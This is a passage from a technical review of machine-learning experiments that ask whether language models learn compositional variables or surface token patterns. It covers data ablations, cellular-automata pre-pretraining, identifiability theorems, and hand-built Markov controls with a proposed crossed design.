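Researchers can also plant data to measure how much evidence a model needs before it learns a rule. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 163 million parameters to compare countries by area. They mixed ordinary text with sentences that name two countries and then the larger one. They kept each mix at about a billion tokens and trained the models on it for two passes.

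To find out how a model was choosing, the researchers tried to predict its answers from how often the training text had mentioned each country so far, which country came first in the question, and the countries' true areas. They measured the importance of each factor by how much less accurate the predictions were without it. Large countries tend to be mentioned more, so choosing the country mentioned more often is a workable shortcut.

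| Share of comparison sentences | Tokens per pass | What best explains the model's later answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | position in the question |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | position in the question |
| 0.1% | 1 million | true area, which starts to matter around step 2,500 |
| 1% | 10 million | true area, which starts to matter within 1,000 steps |

In all four conditions, frequency mattered most at around step 200, and its effect had faded by step 1,000. At 0.1%, the models then chose by position for a time before they learned to compare areas, but at 1% they skipped that stage. In a separate run at 1%, the researchers withheld a fifth of the country pairs, and the true areas came to matter about as much for those pairs as for familiar ones.

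Chan and colleagues describe this as a critical density of task data. The threshold lies between 0.01% and 0.1% for this model and this amount of training. But density and the number of examples changed together. At roughly 20 tokens per sentence, 0.01% is about 5,000 comparisons per pass, far fewer than the 23,000-plus possible pairs. Longer training or a larger corpus with the same density might give a different result.

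They also varied how evenly the data mentions different countries. When both the ordinary text and the comparison sentences mentioned countries about equally often, the frequency shortcut nearly disappeared and models learned the correct comparison earliest. In the Omniglot experiments, an uneven distribution helped instead, because models could memorise the common characters. Knowing only the common countries is less useful, because a comparison requires knowing about both countries. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that making mentions more even also changed which passages the models were trained on, and therefore the topics covered.

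Similar stages appeared in OLMo-2 models trained on ordinary text alone. The 1B and 7B models never learned to compare areas. The 13B model learned after about a trillion tokens, and the 32B model after about 400 billion. Because these models differ in size and nobody changed their data, comparing them can't establish that the density of comparisons was responsible.

The success on withheld pairs suggests that the model learns something reusable about each country. Storing about 215 areas takes much less capacity than storing 23,000 answers, which fits the composition explanation. However, a model could also learn a score for each country from how often it appears as the answer, because large countries are the answer in most of their comparisons. That score would come from token counts and would also work for new pairs. The study measured only the models' choices, so it doesn't show which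 variable they used.

### Training on cellular automata before text

A more drastic intervention replaces language with data without words. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026), models first learned to predict the behaviour of cellular automata, which are grids where each cell changes according to its neighbours, as in Conway's Game of Life. Each grid had 12 by 12 cells, and each cell had ten possible states. A small random neural network determined a cell's next state from the three-by-three block around it. Each two-by-two patch became one token, giving 10⁴ = 10,000 possible tokens.

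Each sequence of grids came from a different random network, so a model had to infer the rule from the earlier grids. The models read 164 million grid tokens before training on text, code or mathematics. Lee and colleagues kept the weights from the first stage but replaced the input and output vectors, which were specific to the grid tokens.

For a model with 3 billion parameters, starting with automata lowered perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the loss) on educational web text by about 6%, a fall in loss of roughly 0.06. The model reached the same perplexity that a model trained only on text ended with, and did so 1.6 times as fast. Automata worked better as a first stage than nested brackets and, in another comparison, better than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

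Resetting the attention weights after the first stage removed more of the benefit than resetting any other part. Models trained on automata had 22 times as many induction-like attention heads as untrained models. Lee and colleagues conclude that attention learned general ways of inferring rules from context. That fits the composition explanation, because each sequence has a hidden rule that applies everywhere on the grid. But repeated local patterns could also have produced the induction-like heads, and training on ordinary text produces them too.

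In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) found that much of the benefit came from how the initial token vectors were set. Under the original settings, they reproduced the benefit, a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. When they drew the initial token vectors from a much narrower range of values, pre-pretraining and training on text alone both improved, but training on text alone improved more, and the gap closed. Lee and colleagues had compared automata with another way of setting the initial weights and still found an advantage, but that control evidently didn't cover this change.

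Stern and colleagues then added synthetic data to different amounts of text and tried several ways of setting the initial weights. For a model with 336 million parameters, automata and nested brackets still helped with 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the advantage was gone by a billion tokens.

In these experiments, the synthetic data was added to the usual training, so the models also received more computation. When the researchers fixed the total amount of computation, spending some of it on synthetic data never gave a lower loss on text. This was true for a model with 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens, and even with only 100 million tokens of text, where the alternative was to train on the same text repeatedly.

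They point to another problem with earlier comparisons. Training in two stages usually resets the optimizer, the part of the training program that uses past updates to set the size of new ones. When both stages used text, this reset raised the final loss. Lee and colleagues' text-first models went through this reset, which may have made automata look better by comparison.

The models also lost what they had learned from the synthetic data once training switched to text, much as Pythia and OLMo lost the planted family tree. Mixing the synthetic data in throughout training prevented this forgetting but didn't significantly improve prediction of text.

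Loss and transfer are indirect evidence of whether a model has learned concepts. A small fall in loss could come from useful variables, general copying circuits, or weights that are easier to train. Changing the initial token vectors closed the gap, so the reported gain isn't good evidence for useful variables or copying circuits. Replacing text with automata also changes the vocabulary, the sequence lengths and the whole distribution of patterns, so even a lasting gain wouldn't show which property of the automata caused it.

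### The experiments compared

| Study | Change to training | Main result | Explanation it favours | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues (2022) | More repeats within a sequence | Better copying, weaker memory | Token patterns | Fewer different characters per sequence |
| Chen and colleagues (2024) | No phrases with parallel templates | In-context accuracy down 51% | Neither | Possibly topic and vocabulary |
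| Wang and Murfet | No runs of spaces, or added runs of brackets | A grouping disappears or appears | Token patterns | Token frequencies |
| Wang and Murfet | No loss on repeated pairs | Almost no induction heads | Token patterns | Responses to some other tokens |
| Wang and Murfet | More near misses among bracket strings | All models count instead of checking nesting | Neither | Duplicates and fewer other errors |
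| Sobotka and colleagues | No shared properties | Within-category advantage disappears | Both | Apparently all sentences about the tested entity |
| Chan and colleagues (2026) | More comparison sentences | Correct comparisons between 0.01% and 0.1% | Both | Number of examples |
| Lee and colleagues | Automata before text | Perplexity down by up to 6% | Neither | Almost every statistic of the first stage |
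| Stern and colleagues | The same, with different initial weights | Gap closes | Neither | Initial token vectors, on purpose |

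## What changes to training data can and cannot separate

A model is trained only on samples from the process that generated its data, so parts of that process can affect training only by changing the probabilities of token sequences. If two processes give every sequence the same probability, no experiment on trained models can tell them apart.

Suppose one program stores a colour (red or blue) and a shape (circle or square). At each step it keeps the colour with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches it, does the same for the shape, and outputs a single token for the combination. Another program stores neither and draws the next token using the current token's row in a four-by-four table of probabilities. With the right table, the two programs generate the same sequences with the same probabilities.

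Every distribution has alternative generators like these. Shai and colleagues note that any distribution over sequences can be described by a generalised hidden Markov model, whose hidden state need not be a list of probabilities. This description has a single latent space, whatever parts the source had. We can also describe data from any source as having parts, by numbering the tokens in binary and letting a program generate the digits one at a time, each depending on everything before it.

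A training-data ablation compares two distributions. The phrase "patterns without composition" has no clear meaning until the experimenter specifies which kind of parts the data lacks and which statistics it keeps.

A learner may also learn parts that the source never had. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the example of Conway's Game of Life. Its rule updates each cell using only that cell and its neighbours, but a predictor without the time to simulate every step would benefit from learning about the moving shapes that emerge, their speeds and their collisions.

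In one experiment, each sequence begins with the transition table of a random chain over eight symbols, with part of the table missing, and continues with 512 symbols from that chain. The program that generates the data has the full table. The transformer has to estimate the missing probabilities from the symbols so far, and its final loss was as low as that strategy allows. So the composition explanation has to be about parts that help a predictor with limited computation, which can differ from the parts of the source.

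### A matched control with four tokens

The coloured shapes are simple enough for us to build a control by hand. The table gives the probability of each next token. Where a cell has two numbers, the second is for the control.

| Current token | red circle | red square | blue circle | blue square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | 0.81 | 0.09 → 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 → 0.09 |
| red square | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
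| blue circle | 0.09 | 0.01 → 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.09 → 0.01 |
| blue square | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

The control swaps the probabilities of the two squares after a circle and changes nothing else. This makes its table circulant, like the one for the seasons. Every token still fills a quarter of all positions. Every row still contains the same four numbers, so the entropy rate, the lowest possible average loss per token, is 0.938 bits in both cases.

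We can compare eigenvalues to check that the independent factors are gone. The table for a two-state process has the eigenvalue 1 and one other real eigenvalue, here 0.8. When two such processes run independently, the eigenvalues of the combined table are the products, 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.64. The control's table has eigenvalues 1, 0.8 and 0.72 ± 0.08i. Products of real numbers are real, so no two independent two-state processes could have generated the control data, however we label the tokens.

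But the control still has compositional structure. The shape persists with probability 0.9, and so does the colour, except that the colour changes 90% of the time when a circle changes to a square. We can therefore describe the control as two parts, shape and colour, with shape influencing colour. Since the control lacks only the independence of these parts, a comparison with it can test only whether that independence matters.

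The frequencies of neighbouring pairs also had to change. In both data sets the next token depends only on the current one, so these frequencies determine all the other statistics. A control with the same pair frequencies would either be the original process or contain new dependencies across three or more tokens.

Only nine tables keep 0.81 on the diagonal, the same three other numbers in every row, and all four tokens equally common, because each column must then contain exactly one 0.01. Three of them describe two independent factors, and the other six are the control with the tokens renamed.

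Unlike the original, all six also have a direction in time. In the control, a red square follows a red circle 1% of the time, but a red circle follows a red square 9% of the time. In the original, both figures are 9%. We can't remove this difference with two-state factors because they look the same forwards and backwards, but three-state factors can have a direction.

So both explanations predict that a network would learn separate variables for colour and shape from the original data but not from the control. Under the composition explanation, this difference would be due to the independent factors, and under the token-pattern explanation, to the pair counts.

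The control also needs more dimensions. If we take the logarithm of every probability and subtract each row's average, the row for a red circle in the original data becomes (2.2, 0, 0, −2.2). The row for a blue square is its negative, and the other two rows are also negatives of each other, so the four rows span two dimensions. In the control they span three. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) calls the number of dimensions that affect a model's output its effective complexity, and proves that all models with the same next-token probabilities share it. Any perfect predictor therefore has an effective complexity of 2 on the original data and 3 on the control, so finding fewer dimensions for the original would not be evidence that networks prefer parts.

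Giving the factors unequal persistence solves this problem. If colour persists with probability 0.9 and shape with probability 0.8, each row of the transition matrix contains 0.72, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02. For the control, we swap the 0.18 and the 0.08 after red squares and blue circles. Colour then changes more readily than shape after those tokens, while shape still changes more readily after the other two. Both data sets have the same token frequencies and entropy rate (1.19 bits), and both need two dimensions. The control has eigenvalues 0.70 ± 0.10i, so again it can't come from two independent two-state factors. One difference remains unmatched, which is that the factored data has the same statistics when reversed in time and the control doesn't.

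### What else changes with composition

Real experiments involve more differences than this, and five of them come up repeatedly:

| Property | Why it tends to change | How to match or vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy rate | Removing a part usually makes tokens less predictable | Move the same probabilities to different cells |
| Loss a network can reach | Some regularities take too much computation to use | Compare models at equal loss as well as after equal training |
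| Diversity of contexts | Parts combine in many ways, so each combination is rarer | Fix the number of distinct contexts and their repeats, then vary each alone |
| Long-range dependence | Slowly changing parts link distant tokens | Measure the information that tokens share at each distance |
| Dimensions needed | Independent parts need fewer | Match the rank of the log-probabilities, and train networks of several widths |

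Two data sets with the same entropy rate can still differ in the loss that a network can reach. Finzi and colleagues trained models on three cellular automata, in which a simple rule updates a row of 64 cells 48 times. The models had to predict the final row from the starting row. The starting row determines the final one, so the lowest possible loss is zero for all three rules. The models reached zero loss quickly with rule 15, made no progress with rule 30, and improved slowly throughout training with rule 54. A data set that a network can't learn is a poor control for one that it can, even if an ideal predictor would reach the same loss on both.

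Long-range dependence is hard to match exactly. In the first four-token example, a token carries 1.06 bits of information about the next token in both the original data and the control. It carries 0.64 bits about the token two steps ahead in the original and 0.63 in the control. For the token five steps ahead, the figures are 0.16 and 0.13. These differences don't affect an ideal predictor, which needs only the current token, but a network that relied on earlier tokens would do slightly better on the original.

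Two recent papers change one property at a time. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) studies models that must chain two facts. Its full training set presents some single facts in the form they take as the second step of a chain. Three ablations each change only one part of this set. One removes the specially formatted facts for familiar cases, another uses the format for only some of the facts reserved for testing, and the third removes all two-step examples. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) varies model size, training data coverage and the number of irrelevant tokens (from 0 to 15) in separate experiments.

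Such designs isolate one property much better than deleting text does, because deleting text to remove one property often removes others. For example, the taxonomy ablation apparently removed every sentence about one of the entities it tested. But changing one property at a time can't show whether two properties matter only in combination.

### When prediction can recover the hidden parts

If a network still learns some variables after an experimenter has matched everything, samples alone can't guarantee that those variables are the parts of the source rather than some other description of the same data. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any set of two or more independent continuous factors, there are infinitely many ways to remix them into new variables that have the same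 distribution and each depend on every original factor. A generator based on the remixed variables produces the same data, so a method that separates one set of factors must mix up the other.

The four tokens show the problem if we ignore their order. Each makes up a quarter of the data, so colour and shape behave like two independent fair coins. We can also call red circles and blue squares "matched" and the other two tokens "unmatched". The same is then true of colour and matching, so the token frequencies give no reason to prefer colour and shape over colour and matching.

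The order of the tokens distinguishes shape from matching. In the original data, the shape changes 10% of the time whether or not the colour changes. Matching changes 90% of the time when the colour changes and 10% when it doesn't, so colour and matching aren't independent from step to step. Locatello and colleagues' theorem is about separate samples, and they note that sequences such as videos can supply extra information about the factors, which is a good reason not to apply the theorem directly to sequence models.

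They also trained more than 12,000 image models, using six methods, seven data sets and 50 random starts for each setting. The random start and the settings seemed to matter more than the method. They found no reliable way to identify the models with well-separated factors without knowing the true factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) concludes that separation needs either some form of supervision or inductive biases, which may make a model learn one description rather than another.

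More recent theorems deal with next-token prediction. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, show that under certain conditions a model's final activations satisfy

**f**(**x**) ≈ **A** [log *p*(**c**ᵢ | **x**)]ᵢ + **b**

Here **x** is the context, each **c**ᵢ is one combination of values of the hidden concepts, and **A** and **b** are the same for all contexts. The activations are then a linear function of the log-probabilities of the concepts. This is a strong result, but it depends on several assumptions:

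- The concepts are discrete, and they account for all the dependence between the context and the next token.
- The model has learned the true next-token probabilities perfectly.
- The tokens' output vectors are varied enough to span the whole space of activations.
- The context and the next token together almost determine the concepts.
- For a suitable set of tokens, exchanging one for another barely changes the probabilities of the concepts, with or without the context.

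The last two assumptions are in tension because together they require contexts to reveal nearly everything about the concepts and tokens to add almost nothing. The logarithm also becomes infinite when a context rules out a concept. This happens in the four-token data, where each token rules out three of the four states.

The list in the formula has one log-probability for each combination of concept values. Two concepts with two values each give four log-probabilities, and so does a single concept with four values. We therefore can't use the theorem to tell whether the model has separate variables for colour and shape.

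*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) derives a version in which the activations are approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of individual concepts. This step is easy if the concepts are independent given the context, because the log-probability of a combination is then a sum with one term per concept. Keeping a separate belief about each concept also loses no information under this condition.

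Marconato and colleagues start from the model's output instead of a hidden source. If two models give the same next-token probabilities, the parts of their activations that affect the output are the same up to an invertible linear map. Under suitable conditions, certain linear properties, such as a direction that separates English from other languages, therefore hold in all such models or in none.

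*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that a perfect next-token predictor's activations can still vary in directions that its output map ignores. Information that matters only for later tokens could be in those directions, so these theorems don't guarantee that a model has it.

### Changing the learner and keeping the data

If a variable appears in every kind of network trained on the same data, the data is the likely cause. If it appears in only some of them, the data alone doesn't fully explain it. Experiments that vary the kind of network therefore usefully complement training-data ablations, and they don't need a matched control data set.

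The training objective alone can make a large difference to what a model learns. *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction* (Cai and Shi, 2026) studies models that fill in hidden tokens from visible ones. Suppose the data comes from two sources, such as code and prose. Once the visible tokens show which source is active, its overall frequency hardly affects the prediction. A model can then have almost the lowest possible loss while being badly wrong about how common each source is.

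If β is the probability that a given source is active, given the visible tokens, the average of β(1 − β) measures the remaining uncertainty about whether it is active. Cai and Shi prove that the extra loss from getting the frequencies wrong is roughly proportional to this average. In the earlier lines of shapes that are mostly red or mostly blue, the average is 0.25 when no shapes are visible, 0.09 with one visible, 0.025 with three and 0.0005 with ten. The training signal about the frequency of mostly red lines is therefore roughly 500 times weaker with ten shapes visible than with none. The average is taken over all training examples, so hiding every shape in 1% of them would make the signal about six times as strong as always showing ten.

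Next-token prediction doesn't have this blind spot, because the model must predict the first token without any context. Cai and Shi tested the theory only with exact calculations and gradient descent on the frequencies, so the blind spot's effect on large networks is still unclear. But it is a reason to repeat experiments with both objectives. Wang and colleagues at Oxford, for instance, always hid two of the seven tokens in the BAA language.

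A model can also minimize some objectives without learning anything about the data. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* notes that a model that predicts its own next activations instead of the next token can achieve zero loss by making all its activations the same.

The order of prediction also affects what a model learns. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on the same chess games written in two orders, with the moves either before or after the final board. Working out the moves from the board is harder than the reverse. With enough computation, the models given the board first had a higher loss but learned more structure, according to a measure based on how the loss falls during training. With little computation, the difference disappeared. The video-object study likewise found that a network trained to predict the next frame separated objects better than one trained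 on single frames.

A network's width, like the size of its initial weights, affects whether it forms new features. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) explain in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* that very wide networks behave approximately like kernel models, which keep their features fixed and learn only how to combine them. If a data ablation removes a variable from a narrow network but makes no difference to a very wide one, the data mattered only because the narrow network could form new features.

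### Baselines, edits and withheld combinations

A probe's score means little without a comparison. Probing an untrained network shows how much of the score comes from the architecture and random weights. Shai and colleagues used a set of untrained models to estimate how much the factors' directions overlap by chance, which is better than using a single randomly initialized model. Probing static word vectors shows how much of the score fixed associations can produce, and they can account for a lot of what probes find.

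The representations being compared should also have the same number of dimensions, because probes tend to score higher when they have more dimensions to use. In Barenholtz's study, the language models represent each name with 2,560 or 4,096 dimensions, while the word vectors have 300. Barenholtz therefore also compared them after reducing every representation to 300 dimensions.

Even a clean geometric pattern may not indicate separate parts. In the example with unequal factors, the centred log-probabilities after red square, minus those after red circle, plus those after blue circle, exactly equal those after blue square. The same equation holds in the control, which has no independent factors, so it does not by itself show that colour and shape are separate variables.

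Editing the activations can distinguish the two cases. After a red circle, the next token is red with probability 0.90. In the original data, adding the activation difference between red square and red circle changes the balance between circles and squares but leaves the probability of red at 0.90. In the control, the same edit lowers it to 0.80.

The factor experiments are also limited because, in Shai and colleagues' artificial processes, each factor's belief state corresponds one-to-one to the probabilities of that factor's next symbol. A probe that finds the belief state might therefore be finding only the information the model needs to predict the next symbol. This problem doesn't arise in processes where different beliefs imply the same next-token probabilities, such as the one with two random bits and a third that compares them.

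Testing a model on combinations withheld from training measures carry-over more directly, but a model that fails may still represent the components separately. Lippl and Stachenfeld analysed kernel models whose inputs already separate the components perfectly. Given a new combination of two components, such a model can only add a value for the first to a value for the second. It can therefore learn to add the values of two symbols, but it can't learn from A = B and B = C that A = C, because adding a value for each item can't determine whether the two are equivalent.

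The choice of training combinations matters even for tasks that such models can solve. A model may memorize part of each answer for the exact combination, which doesn't help with a new one. It may also rely on a component that happens to correlate with the right answer in the training set. Lippl and Stachenfeld found that their theory captured the behaviour of several kinds of deep image network on such tasks. An experiment should therefore withhold several sets of combinations and include some tasks that don't reduce to addition.

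### A crossed design

To separate token regularities from composition, an experiment needs data for all four combinations of the two being present or absent. This is possible for a narrow regularity, such as informative pair counts, but not if "token regularity" means every statistic of the tokens, because composition acts only through those statistics. The data with unequal factors and its control provide two of the four combinations.

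For the other two, let every line consist of groups of three tokens, starting from a marked beginning. Number the tokens 0 (red circle), 1 (red square), 2 (blue circle) and 3 (blue square). The first two tokens in a group are random, and a rule determines the third:

- With the bitwise rule, the third token is blue if the first two differ in colour and red otherwise. It is a square if they differ in shape and a circle otherwise.
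- With the cyclic rule, we add the first two numbers and subtract 4 if the sum is 4 or more.

In both languages, all 16 possible groups are equally common, no two tokens are correlated, and the lowest possible loss is 1.33 bits per token. Both also use the same rule for shape. The cyclic rule differs from the bitwise rule only when the first two tokens are both squares, where it gives the opposite colour. Colour and shape are therefore independent parts under the bitwise rule but not under the cyclic one.

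| Data | If only pair counts matter | If wider token patterns are enough | If independent parts matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal factors: informative pairs, independent parts | Separate colour and shape | Separate colour and shape | Separate colour and shape |
| Its control: informative pairs, no independent parts | Two dimensions, but no separate colour and shape | The same | The same in the end, perhaps after a stage with separate parts |
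| Bitwise rule: uninformative pairs, independent parts | No learning | Learns the 16 groups | Separate colour and shape, which carry over to withheld groups |
| Cyclic rule: uninformative pairs, no independent parts | No learning | Learns the 16 groups about as fast | A separate shape variable but no separate colour variable |

The three accounts make the same prediction for the first case, which resembles much of the data in existing experiments. Comparing the bitwise and cyclic rules is more informative. Both rules have the same number of groups with the same frequencies, so token pattern counts give no reason to expect one to be easier than the other. If networks learn the bitwise rule faster or use fewer dimensions for it, that would favour the composition explanation.

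Withholding a group from training gives a sharper test. Suppose no group in the training data starts with a red square followed by a blue square. The third token should be a blue circle under the bitwise rule and a red circle under the cyclic rule. A network that has only memorised the other 15 groups has no basis for predicting either. If a network trained on the cyclic rule predicts a blue circle, it has treated colour and shape as separate even though its training data contradicts this. Withholding a group makes the pair counts slightly uneven, but equally so in both languages. Researchers could repeat the test with each of the 16 groups.

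The control for the unequal factors can test for a bias towards parts. A network with this bias should at first act as if colour and shape each persist with probability 0.85, the average in that data, which would put its loss about 0.02 nats above the minimum. The theory of deep linear networks predicts no such stage, because the two strongest modes already include how colour and shape affect each other. The result would help answer the question the noise experiment left open, which is whether networks favour parts because they are parts or learn the most useful patterns first.
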